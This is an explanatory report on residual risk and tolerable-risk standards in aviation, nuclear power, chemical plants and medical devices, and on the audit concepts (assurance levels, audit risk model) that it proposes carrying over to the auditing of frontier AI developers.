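# Residual risk in safety-regulated industries and realistic expectations for auditing advanced AI

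## What is residual risk, and what does an audit promise?

Residual risk is the risk that remains in an activity after its operators have put all their chosen safety measures in place. Airlines, nuclear power stations and makers of medical devices all carry some, even though they operate under strict rules and outsiders check their work. An audit is one such check, in which a qualified outsider examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and reports whether the claims are true or whether the organisation meets a standard. Both ideas come from older industries, and policy researchers now want to apply them to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. What an audit of these companies could establish depends on how much risk can remain in something that people call safe, and on what auditors undertake to find.

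### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once measures to reduce it are in place. ISO's risk management standard *Medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971, uses almost the same wording.

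An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and the hazard is too large a dose. ISO/IEC give designers an order of priority: make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the user. In this invented example, the designer might choose a reservoir too small to hold a lethal dose for an adult, add a valve that closes when the drug flows too fast, and print a warning in the manual. The order reflects experience that properties of the design tend to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. There is still some chance that the valve sticks when the patient is a small child and the nurse has not read the manual. That chance, combined with the injury that would follow, is part of the pump's residual risk.

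Anyone who quotes a residual risk has to say which protective measures it accounts for. The IEC distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's in the *residual risk* entry (2013) of Electropedia, its online vocabulary. A hospital that trains its nurses well runs a lower risk from a device than the manufacturer estimated before shipping it. The estimate also covers only the hazards that somebody has recognised. ISO/IEC describe "safe" as protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so an unrecognised hazard adds to the real residual risk but not to the estimate.

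According to ISO/IEC, all products and systems include hazards and therefore keep some residual risk. ISO/IEC defines *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and *tolerable risk* as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The designer identifies the users and the hazards, estimates the risk, and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the process until it is tolerable. Reducing the risk further costs money and makes the product less useful. A pump would have no risk of overdose only if it delivered no drug. A new safety measure can also bring a new risk. For example, the pump's valve might close by mistake and cut off a drug that the patient needs.

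British safety law starts from the same premise. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), written for the general public by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that there is no such thing as "nil risk". Even someone who stays at home all day runs the risk of a house fire. The law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators refuse some risks outright and regard others as too small to need further precautions, and the thresholds vary between industries.

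ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but HSE distinguishes them. For HSE, accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is, while tolerating one means living with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it, and continuing to reduce it where possible. HSE's distinction is more useful for reading an auditor's report, because the operator still has work to do on a risk that is merely tolerable. ISO/IEC similarly ask for a review of the tolerable level whenever new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable.

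### Audits, and what people confuse with them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process. A qualified party examines the activities, records, technologies and claims of an organisation, called the *auditee*, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

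An *inspection* is usually narrower and more focused on the physical plant. HSE describes government inspectors who visit nuclear installations to check compliance with the certificates that allow operators to dispose of radioactive waste, and who take samples of the effluent. *Certification* is a formal declaration by a recognised body that a product or organisation has met a named standard. The law may require it, as US law began to do for parts of aviation in 1926. Companies sometimes pay for it voluntarily because customers avoid products without it, which is how Brundage and colleagues explain the business of testing organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories. A certificate describes the product as examined, so later changes to the product can make the certificate out of date.

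A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer or operator normally writes it. The pump's safety case might be that an overdose is sufficiently unlikely because the reservoir is small, the valve closed in every test, and the hospital trains its staff. Inspectors can supply some of the evidence, and an auditor can check whether the evidence is genuine and whether the conclusion follows from it.

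People bring three different questions to an auditor, and often do not notice which of them the auditor has answered.

- **Is a claim true?** The manufacturer states that the valve closed in all of 1,000 bench tests. The auditor goes through the test records, or repeats some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues call this *verification*.
- **Is a standard met?** The auditor compares the manufacturer's procedures with the requirements of ISO 14971, one by one.
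- **Is the thing safe?** The auditor would have to judge whether the residual risk lies at or below the tolerable level.

A pump can meet both the claim and the standard and still be dangerous. The bench tests may have used water where the hospital uses a thicker drug. The ISO standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its criteria were lax. The *Risk Lexicon* from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards notes that some regulators use the likelihood of non-compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of a hazard. This shortcut is reasonable only where the rule closely tracks the harm.

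To judge whether a system is safe, an auditor needs a stated level of tolerable risk, which society or its regulators should set, and evidence strong enough to show that the actual risk is no higher. The auditor can then treat safety as one more standard, though a demanding one. If either is missing, an auditor who calls the system "safe" is giving a personal opinion.

Who does the measuring also matters. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international rules for auditors, distinguishes two arrangements in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). In an *attestation engagement*, someone other than the auditor, often the company itself, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor checks the result. In a *direct engagement*, the auditor does the measuring. An auditor who runs the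 valve tests depends less on the manufacturer's choice of test than one who reads the manufacturer's log.

### Levels of assurance and the expectation gap

Even when the question is clear, the auditor has limited confidence in the answer. The degree of confidence is called the *level of assurance*, and the IAASB recognises two levels.

For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, for instance that a company's emissions figures are correct in all material respects, meaning free of errors large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The IAASB still requires that this work be likely to raise users' confidence to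 a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". To a lay reader, "the figures are correct" and "we saw nothing wrong with the figures" may sound alike, but the value of the second statement depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

Reasonable assurance is the higher level, but it is not a guarantee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, describes it in *AS 1000* (2024) as high but not absolute assurance. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the international counterpart, attributes this to the inherent limitations of an audit.

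Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of assurance for audits of AI companies. The grades rank confidence in the audit's findings, so a high grade does not mean that a company is safe. They point out that an auditor could in principle conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The *expectation gap* is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertakes to find. In finance, according to Brundage and colleagues, the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a more modest mandate. Similarly, ISO/IEC say that the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

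The gap is partly the fault of auditors, not only of public confusion. American rules already require auditors to seek reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator, reported in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that they had recently observed shortcomings in how auditors carry out this duty. Clearer reports would correct the public's misunderstanding, but fixing these shortcomings requires better audits.

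### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a compact model of how a wrong opinion comes about. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines *audit risk* as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement. It has three components:

- *Inherent risk* is how prone an item in the accounts is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. A business that takes most of its income in cash is a common example of high inherent risk.
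- *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor catch it in time.
- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a misstatement that exists.

PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of these risks and stops short of a formula. Teaching materials such as AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

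Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 0.5, control risk at 0.4 and detection risk at 0.1. The product is 0.02. Among 100 such companies, a material misstatement arises at 50. The companies' controls miss 40% of these, leaving 20 for the auditor, who finds 18 and misses 2. The 2% is therefore the chance, as judged in advance, that a material misstatement arises and that both the company's controls and the auditor miss it.

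The 2% is different from the auditor's miss rate, which is 10% in this example. It can also differ slightly from the share of clean opinions that are wrong. If the 18 companies correct their accounts, the auditor issues 100 clean opinions, and 2 are wrong. If all 18 refuse, the auditor can issue only 82, and the 2 wrong ones make up 2.4%.

The auditor controls only one of the three factors, detection risk. Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can assess them but not change them. When they are high, the auditor has to compensate by testing more or testing differently.

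| Situation | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Company's controls worsen, audit work unchanged | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Company's controls worsen, auditor halves detection risk | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Company's controls improve, audit work unchanged | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Under the PCAOB's rules, management is responsible for the accounts, and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them.

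All three figures are judgements, and multiplying them gives the right total only if each still holds when the earlier defences have failed. A dishonest manager can falsify an entry, override the control that should have caught it, and then mislead the auditor about both. Detection risk may then be far above 0.1, and an auditor who estimated each factor separately would get a total that is too low.

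Applying the model to safety instead of accounts also requires distinguishing audit risk, which is the risk of a wrong opinion, from residual risk, which is the risk of harm. An audit of the infusion pump with a detection risk of zero would describe the pump's residual risk correctly but would not by itself reduce it. Patients become safer only when the manufacturer, the hospital or a regulator acts on the findings, or when the manufacturer takes more care because it expects an audit.

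### Frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Brundage and colleagues count systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so a system can leave the category without changing. Audits of the developers are now under discussion because customers, insurers and governments cannot verify safety claims themselves when much of the information they would need is confidential, often for good reasons. Developers also judge the safety of their own systems under commercial pressure to release them quickly, and the damage that misuse or failure could do grows as the systems become more capable.

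## How much risk do regulated industries accept, and who decides?

ISO and IEC define tolerable risk by the current values of society. Regulators have four main ways to turn those values into rules that engineers can apply. They fix a limit, require operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, compare a new system with an existing one, or weigh benefit against harm. Most regulators combine at least two, because each has a gap that another can fill.

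### Four ways to set the level

Under a *fixed limit*, the regulator sets a maximum level of risk and forbids any activity that exceeds it, however useful. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the British regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, traces such limits to the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. One objection is that regulators who test against a limit tend to assume the worst case, and so overestimate the risk and impose costs out of proportion to the benefit. A fixed limit also gives an operator just below it no reason to reduce the risk further.

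Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), operators must keep reducing risk even when it is already below the limit. How far they must reduce it depends on technology and prices, so two factories can lawfully run different risks. ALARP sets no maximum risk, so on its own it would let a very dangerous process continue if making it safer were very expensive.

*Comparison* means judging a new risk against an existing one. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, writes that introducing a new aircraft must not increase the risk of accidents caused by system failures. Similarly, under British spaceflight law, launches should not expose the public to any significant risk beyond those of daily life, as HSL's *Spaceports keeping people safe* explains. That aim contains no number, and the government bodies drafting the rules asked HSL, HSE's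 laboratory, how to show that a launch meets it. Comparison also leaves regulators with whatever level of safety the old system reached, whether or not anyone chose it.

Regulators judge medicines by *weighing benefit against harm*. They may approve a cancer drug that kills a few patients if it saves many more, and refuse a headache pill with the same side effects, so there is no single maximum risk for all medicines. The method suits cases where the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit. HSE gives the example of a dam, where people living nearby bear the risk and people further away share the benefits. The method works less well there because the arrangement can be unfair even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

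### Britain's limits and the test of gross disproportion

HSE combines a fixed limit with ALARP. A risk above an upper boundary is unacceptable, and the activity must stop or change, except in rare circumstances. A risk below a lower boundary is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two, operators may run the risk only if it is ALARP. The table gives the boundaries as annual risks of death for one person, and its last column shows the cumulative risk if the annual risk stays constant.

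| Boundary | Annual risk of death | HSE's reasoning | Accumulated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accept | About 1 in 25 over 40 years |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | At least ten times lower than for workers, and about the risk of dying in traffic | About 1 in 125 over 80 years |
| Broadly acceptable, for both | 1 in 1 million | About the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change people's behaviour | About 1 in 12,500 over 80 years |

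HSE based the limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, on the risks of existing jobs. When it examined the figures in 1992, only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. The limit for the public was more contested. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all large industrial plants but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could meet it.

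These limits rarely decide a case because, as HSE notes, risks in most British industries are well below them. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. The ALARP requirement therefore usually determines how far risk must be reduced.

An operator starts with recognised good practice, which HSE expects regardless of the estimated risk. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, the operator then answers two questions: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done so? It can reject a measure as too expensive only if the cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. To compare the two, HSE puts a price on preventing one statistical death, which was about £1.65 million in 2008. This figure, which HSE took from the appraisal of road schemes, expresses what a small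 reduction in many people's risk is worth. HSE stresses that it is not the value of a real person's life.

Suppose that 20 workers at a chemical plant each run an annual risk of death of 1 in 2,000, and that a new shutdown system would halve it for the next 20 years. The calculation goes as follows:

- The system cuts each worker's annual risk by 0.00025.
- Over 20 workers and 20 years, it prevents 20 × 20 × 0.00025 = 0.1 deaths on average.
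- At £1.65 million per death, the benefit is £165,000.
- If the system costs £500,000, the cost is about three times the benefit.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system. Under ALARP, the answer depends on how large the ratio of cost to benefit must be before it counts as gross disproportion. HSE assumed a minimum of 1, rising with the level of risk, and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, but admitted that it was still unclear how the ratio should rise between the two. The operator has to buy the system if the required ratio is 10, but not if it is 2, so much of the decision in a borderline case is left to the inspector's judgement.

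### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers work to a much smaller number, but it applies only to a single *failure condition*, a particular way in which the aircraft's systems can fail, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. A failure condition is *catastrophic* if it would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which in numerical terms means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

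FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s and the British airworthiness rules that followed. The British aviation authority reasoned in three steps:

1. **Take the historical accident rate.** The authority put severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. **Take the share caused by aircraft systems.** It estimated this share at roughly 10%, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one accident in 10 million hours.
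3. **Divide that among the possible failures.** Checking that all the hazards together stayed below 10⁻⁷ was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In one line, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a large fleet accumulates flight hours quickly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, together they fly 3 million hours a year. At that rate, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause a catastrophe about once every 330 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years.

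The inputs are rough. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, of which aircraft systems caused four per 10 million hours. In his account, regulators chose a limit of one per 10 million hours because they wanted an improvement. So the same limit either matches the historical record or is four times stricter, depending on whose accident rate is right. The figure of 100 is also a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk that the authority had in mind.

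The FAA accepts these approximations because it does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the designer calculates it to be. The FAA also gives little weight to a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. If a catastrophe would require two failures, and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the designer must show two things: that the hidden failure is present no more than one time in 1,000, and that, once it is present, the chance of the other failure is no more than about one in 100,000 per hour.

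The FAA relaxes the limit by a factor of about 100 for each step down in a failure's severity. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, may occur up to about once in 10 million hours, and a "major" one up to about once in 100,000.

The FAA says explicitly that its values, including the billion-hour limit, are not accident-rate goals or expectations, though the limit is often mistaken for a promise about how often airliners will crash. The values cover only failures that designers can treat statistically, and the FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to errors by crews and mechanics. The British authority estimated that about 90% of severe accidents were outside the calculation from the start.

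### Safety goals for American nuclear power

US law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, officials spent the early decades approving reactors without quantifying the risk they were accepting, and had no method for doing so until a 1975 study. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to calls for an explicit standard.

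In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted a trial set of safety standards for nuclear plants. For each kind of risk, it proposed a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. It based some of these numbers on a comparison with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It therefore proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

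The final policy, from 1986, compares nuclear risk with everyday life instead. The NRC set two objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

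In 1992, HSE put the annual risk of fatal cancer in Britain, averaged over the whole population, at about 1 in 300. One-tenth of one percent of that is 1 in 300,000, which is about three times HSE's broadly acceptable level and well below its upper limit for the public. The 0.1% rule keeps the nuclear risk small compared with risks people already run, but it also ties the allowance to those risks. If the country's roads and workplaces became more dangerous, a reactor could become more dangerous too and still meet the goal.

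Deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. Engineers can more easily estimate the chance of damage inside the reactor, so the advisory committee also proposed limiting that. Its 1980 goal was less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that would permit an average of one every 100 years. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melting core would release a large amount of radioactivity outside the plant. The NRC later kept both ideas, as *core damage frequency* and *large release frequency*.

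The NRC used the goals in its 1986 policy mainly to develop its guidelines for deciding whether existing plants should make safety improvements. The policy is not a regulation, so a plant does not break the law by missing a goal.

Other parts of the American system are now changing. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to reconsider the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is similar to ALARP. In March 2026, the NRC approved an optional licensing route for new reactor designs that omits the term ALARA. Applicants who use this route propose their own measures of risk and their own safety objectives, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*. The NRC has also proposed an overhaul of its older licensing rules, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission aimed to review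 a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its radiation rules. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Nieh defended the change as "raising the bar on clarity" without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that it would expose workers and the public to higher doses to save the industry money.

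They disagree about whether a fixed limit is enough without a duty to reduce exposure further. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC considered declaring some dose categorically safe but rejected the idea for lack of scientific support. The NRC still assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, so even doses below the limit carry some risk. ALARA requires operators to reduce that risk where they can do so at reasonable cost. The proposal would replace this duty with a "graded approach" and raise some thresholds for public exposure. Nieh expects no major changes at existing reactors. If he is right, the proposal will mainly affect how much shielding designers include in new ones.

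### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. If each of 1,000 people near a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying because of it each year, the plant might kill one person every 100 years on average, or all 1,000 once in 100,000 years. Both cases have the same individual risk and the same average number of deaths, but most people would regard them as different dangers.

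Regulators show the difference on a *frequency-number curve*, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart and see whether the curve crosses it.

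HSE's criterion is a single point on such a chart. HSE calls an accident killing 50 people or more "intolerable" if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based the criterion on Canvey Island, a cluster of fuel and chemical installations beside the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

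HSE extended the point into a line to cover accidents of other sizes. The line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The table applies this line to an invented plant with three possible accidents: a fire that kills 2 people once in 500 years, an explosion that kills 20 once in 1,250 years, and a gas release that kills 100 once in 20,000 years.

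| Deaths (N) | Accidents that kill N or more | Their combined annual frequency | Limit on HSE's line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fire, explosion, gas release | About 1 in 350 | 1 in 200 | Within the limit |
| 20 | Explosion, gas release | About 1 in 1,180 | 1 in 2,000 | Over the limit |
| 50 | Gas release | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Within the limit |
| 100 | Gas release | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Within the limit |

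The plant passes HSE's 50-death criterion easily but fails on accidents that kill 20, which the single point would not reveal.

Some regulators go further and require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be more than ten times rarer. In 1992, HSE justified this by pointing to the effects of a disaster besides deaths. The Chernobyl accident disrupted a whole region, destroyed a source of electricity and spread fear across borders, and any large accident raises questions about who was responsible for safety. The same number of deaths occurring one at a time has few of these effects. In the American proposal of 1980, the NRC's advisers used a coefficient of 1.2 to give extra weight to early deaths in large accidents. If the coefficient is an exponent, as is usual in such formulas, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 separate deaths.

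HSE later became wary of writing this aversion into a formula. In its guidance for chemical sites, it cited research that questioned the practice and preferred to use the average number of deaths as a measure. The aversion then returned as a matter of judgement. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says inspectors should consider the potential for many deaths at once when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. But the legal force was weaker than the word "intolerable" suggests. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to force operators to reduce a risk that was a problem only because it might kill many people at once. Instead, HSE asked them to take cheap measures voluntarily and wait for old plant to wear out.

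HSE has been stricter about new buildings near existing hazards than about buildings already there, so the risk it tolerates depends partly on whether the decision comes before construction. It argues that refusing permission for a housing estate beside a chemical works costs relatively little, while making the works safer for an existing estate can cost a great deal.

Limiting the risk at each site also does not limit the national total. If 50 sites each had a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of an accident killing 50 people or more, Britain could expect such an accident about once a century. In 1988 HSE suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of nuclear reactors. By 1992 it had given up on a collective figure and proposed to limit the risk at each plant, because companies would propose stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would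 be.

### Who decides, and with whose consent

Britain published its limits because a public inquiry recommended it. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE set out what risks it regarded as tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. Some experts opposed this, arguing that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk and that discussing it would provoke objections. HSE published a first version in 1988, invited comments and printed them all. The Hinkley Point inquiry then examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992. HSE concluded that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

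A society gives this consent on behalf of the people at risk. After a debate in Parliament, ministers accepted a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster for the people around Canvey Island, who had not each agreed to it.

The public had less say in the aviation limit. American regulations use the words "extremely improbable", while the figure of one in a billion appears in FAA guidance, which is not legally binding. Officials derived the figure from an accident rate and two round numbers. The advisers who drafted the first U.S. nuclear safety goals saw setting the criteria as mainly a social and political task. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC published a rule limiting those advisers' committee, the ACRS, to reviews required by statute and removing its power to recommend new regulations and receive a reply within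 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive.

Critics object that numerical limits are value judgements presented as measurements. HSE based its 1 in 1,000 limit on the risks that workers in dangerous jobs already ran, and treated doing those jobs as accepting the risk, but a miner with no other job to go to may never have meaningfully accepted it. No calculation shows that a reactor's share of risk should be 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01%. Counting deaths also treats them all alike, and HSE concedes that there are no agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from cancer with a sudden one. Some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable at any probability, and no numerical limit can accommodate that view.

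HSE describes its numerical boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" that reflects what the people involved care about, and as guidelines that public concern can override. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young, even though the historical risk of death was low. The public had supported licensing when HSE consulted them. HSE also takes firm action against landlords who neglect gas safety checks, although the average risk of death from gas was only about 1 in 1.5 million a year. Tenants in badly maintained homes face a much higher risk than the average.

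The reply is persuasive about using numbers. A regulator who approves a reactor without stating a number still accepts some level of risk, as American officials did for two decades, and leaves outsiders nothing definite to dispute. The reply is less persuasive about consent. HSE's consultations drew on people who had the time and knowledge to respond, and the officials who divided an accident rate by 100 consulted nobody who would be on board. Publishing how a limit was derived at least lets later critics find the judgements in it. Barnes's challenge to the limit for the public, for example, led to a benchmark ten times stricter for new nuclear stations.

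## Why do accidents still happen in well-regulated industries?

Airlines and nuclear operators both have records long enough to compare with the risk levels their regulators set. Airlines do about as well as the aviation limit implies, and probably better. Reactor cores have melted several times more often than the American goal allows, although the rate has probably fallen. Some of these accidents fall within the risk that society accepted. Others happened because somebody underestimated a risk, or knew about it and did too little.

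### Airline accidents and the billion-hour limit

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Most accidents are much less serious than the word suggests. The most common kinds in 2025 were tail strikes (the tail scrapes the runway), landing gear problems, aircraft running off the runway, and damage on the ground. An event that hurts nobody still counts if it causes major structural damage and the repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of the hull's value, whichever is lower.

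ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 85 accidents in the same year, or 2.2 per million departures. Only four of these were fatal, and they killed 387 people. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA includes charter and repositioning flights. ICAO's total is higher partly because it also counts accidents that cause serious injuries, for example when turbulence throws a passenger against the ceiling. ICAO also counts deaths on the ground. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025 caused 260 of the 387 deaths, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, 19 of those 260 people were not on the aircraft.

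ICAO and IATA both aim for zero deaths, which airlines did not achieve. But no regulator stops flights because of that, so zero is an aspiration and not a limit. The FAA's figure of one in a billion flight hours is an actual limit, and an accident rate above one per million flights looks about a thousand times worse. The comparison changes once both figures are in the same units. Assume that an average flight lasts two hours:

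- The airlines flew about 77 million hours in 2025, so 51 accidents amount to about 660 per billion hours.
- Eight of the accidents were fatal, which is about 100 per billion hours.
- The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. With the 100 conditions that British officials assumed, all exactly at the limit, system failures alone would cause 100 catastrophes per billion hours.

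Fatal accidents from all causes were therefore about as frequent as the limit allows for system failures alone. If system failures still cause only about a tenth of severe accidents, as those officials estimated, the systems on today's airliners are about ten times safer than the limit requires. The limit also leaves out some failures of the aircraft itself. The FAA has separate rules for the main structure, the aircraft's natural behavior in a stall, and engine parts that burst through their casing.

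One year's accident rate is consistent with the limit, but it cannot show that any particular failure condition meets its limit.

### Reactor accidents and the dispute over what to count

The nuclear record is harder to interpret, because there are few accidents and people disagree about which ones count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted every core meltdown, whether or not radioactivity escaped. They rejected a broader list of 67 nuclear accidents because it included other kinds of events. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted only accidents at commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any damage to a reactor core, even at experimental reactors.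 The industry's own count is the narrowest, with the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* listing only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents.

| Count | Fukushima's three meltdowns count as | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | One | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
| Visualizing Energy | One | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
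| Raju, main count | Three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, alternative count | One | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| World Nuclear Association | One | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Raju counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. This is the right way to estimate how many reactors will be lost, but counting them as one event is better for estimating how often disasters occur, since the same tsunami flooded all three reactors.

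Raju counts between six and eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years of data. If reactors had met the American goal of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there would have been one or two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NRC, because only one of the accidents, at Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

By the World Nuclear Association's count, the world's reactors appear to be right at the goal. But the NRC's goal for large releases of radioactivity is stricter. Raju gives it as one per million reactor-years. Chernobyl and Fukushima both caused large releases, which is about a hundred times as many as that goal allows.

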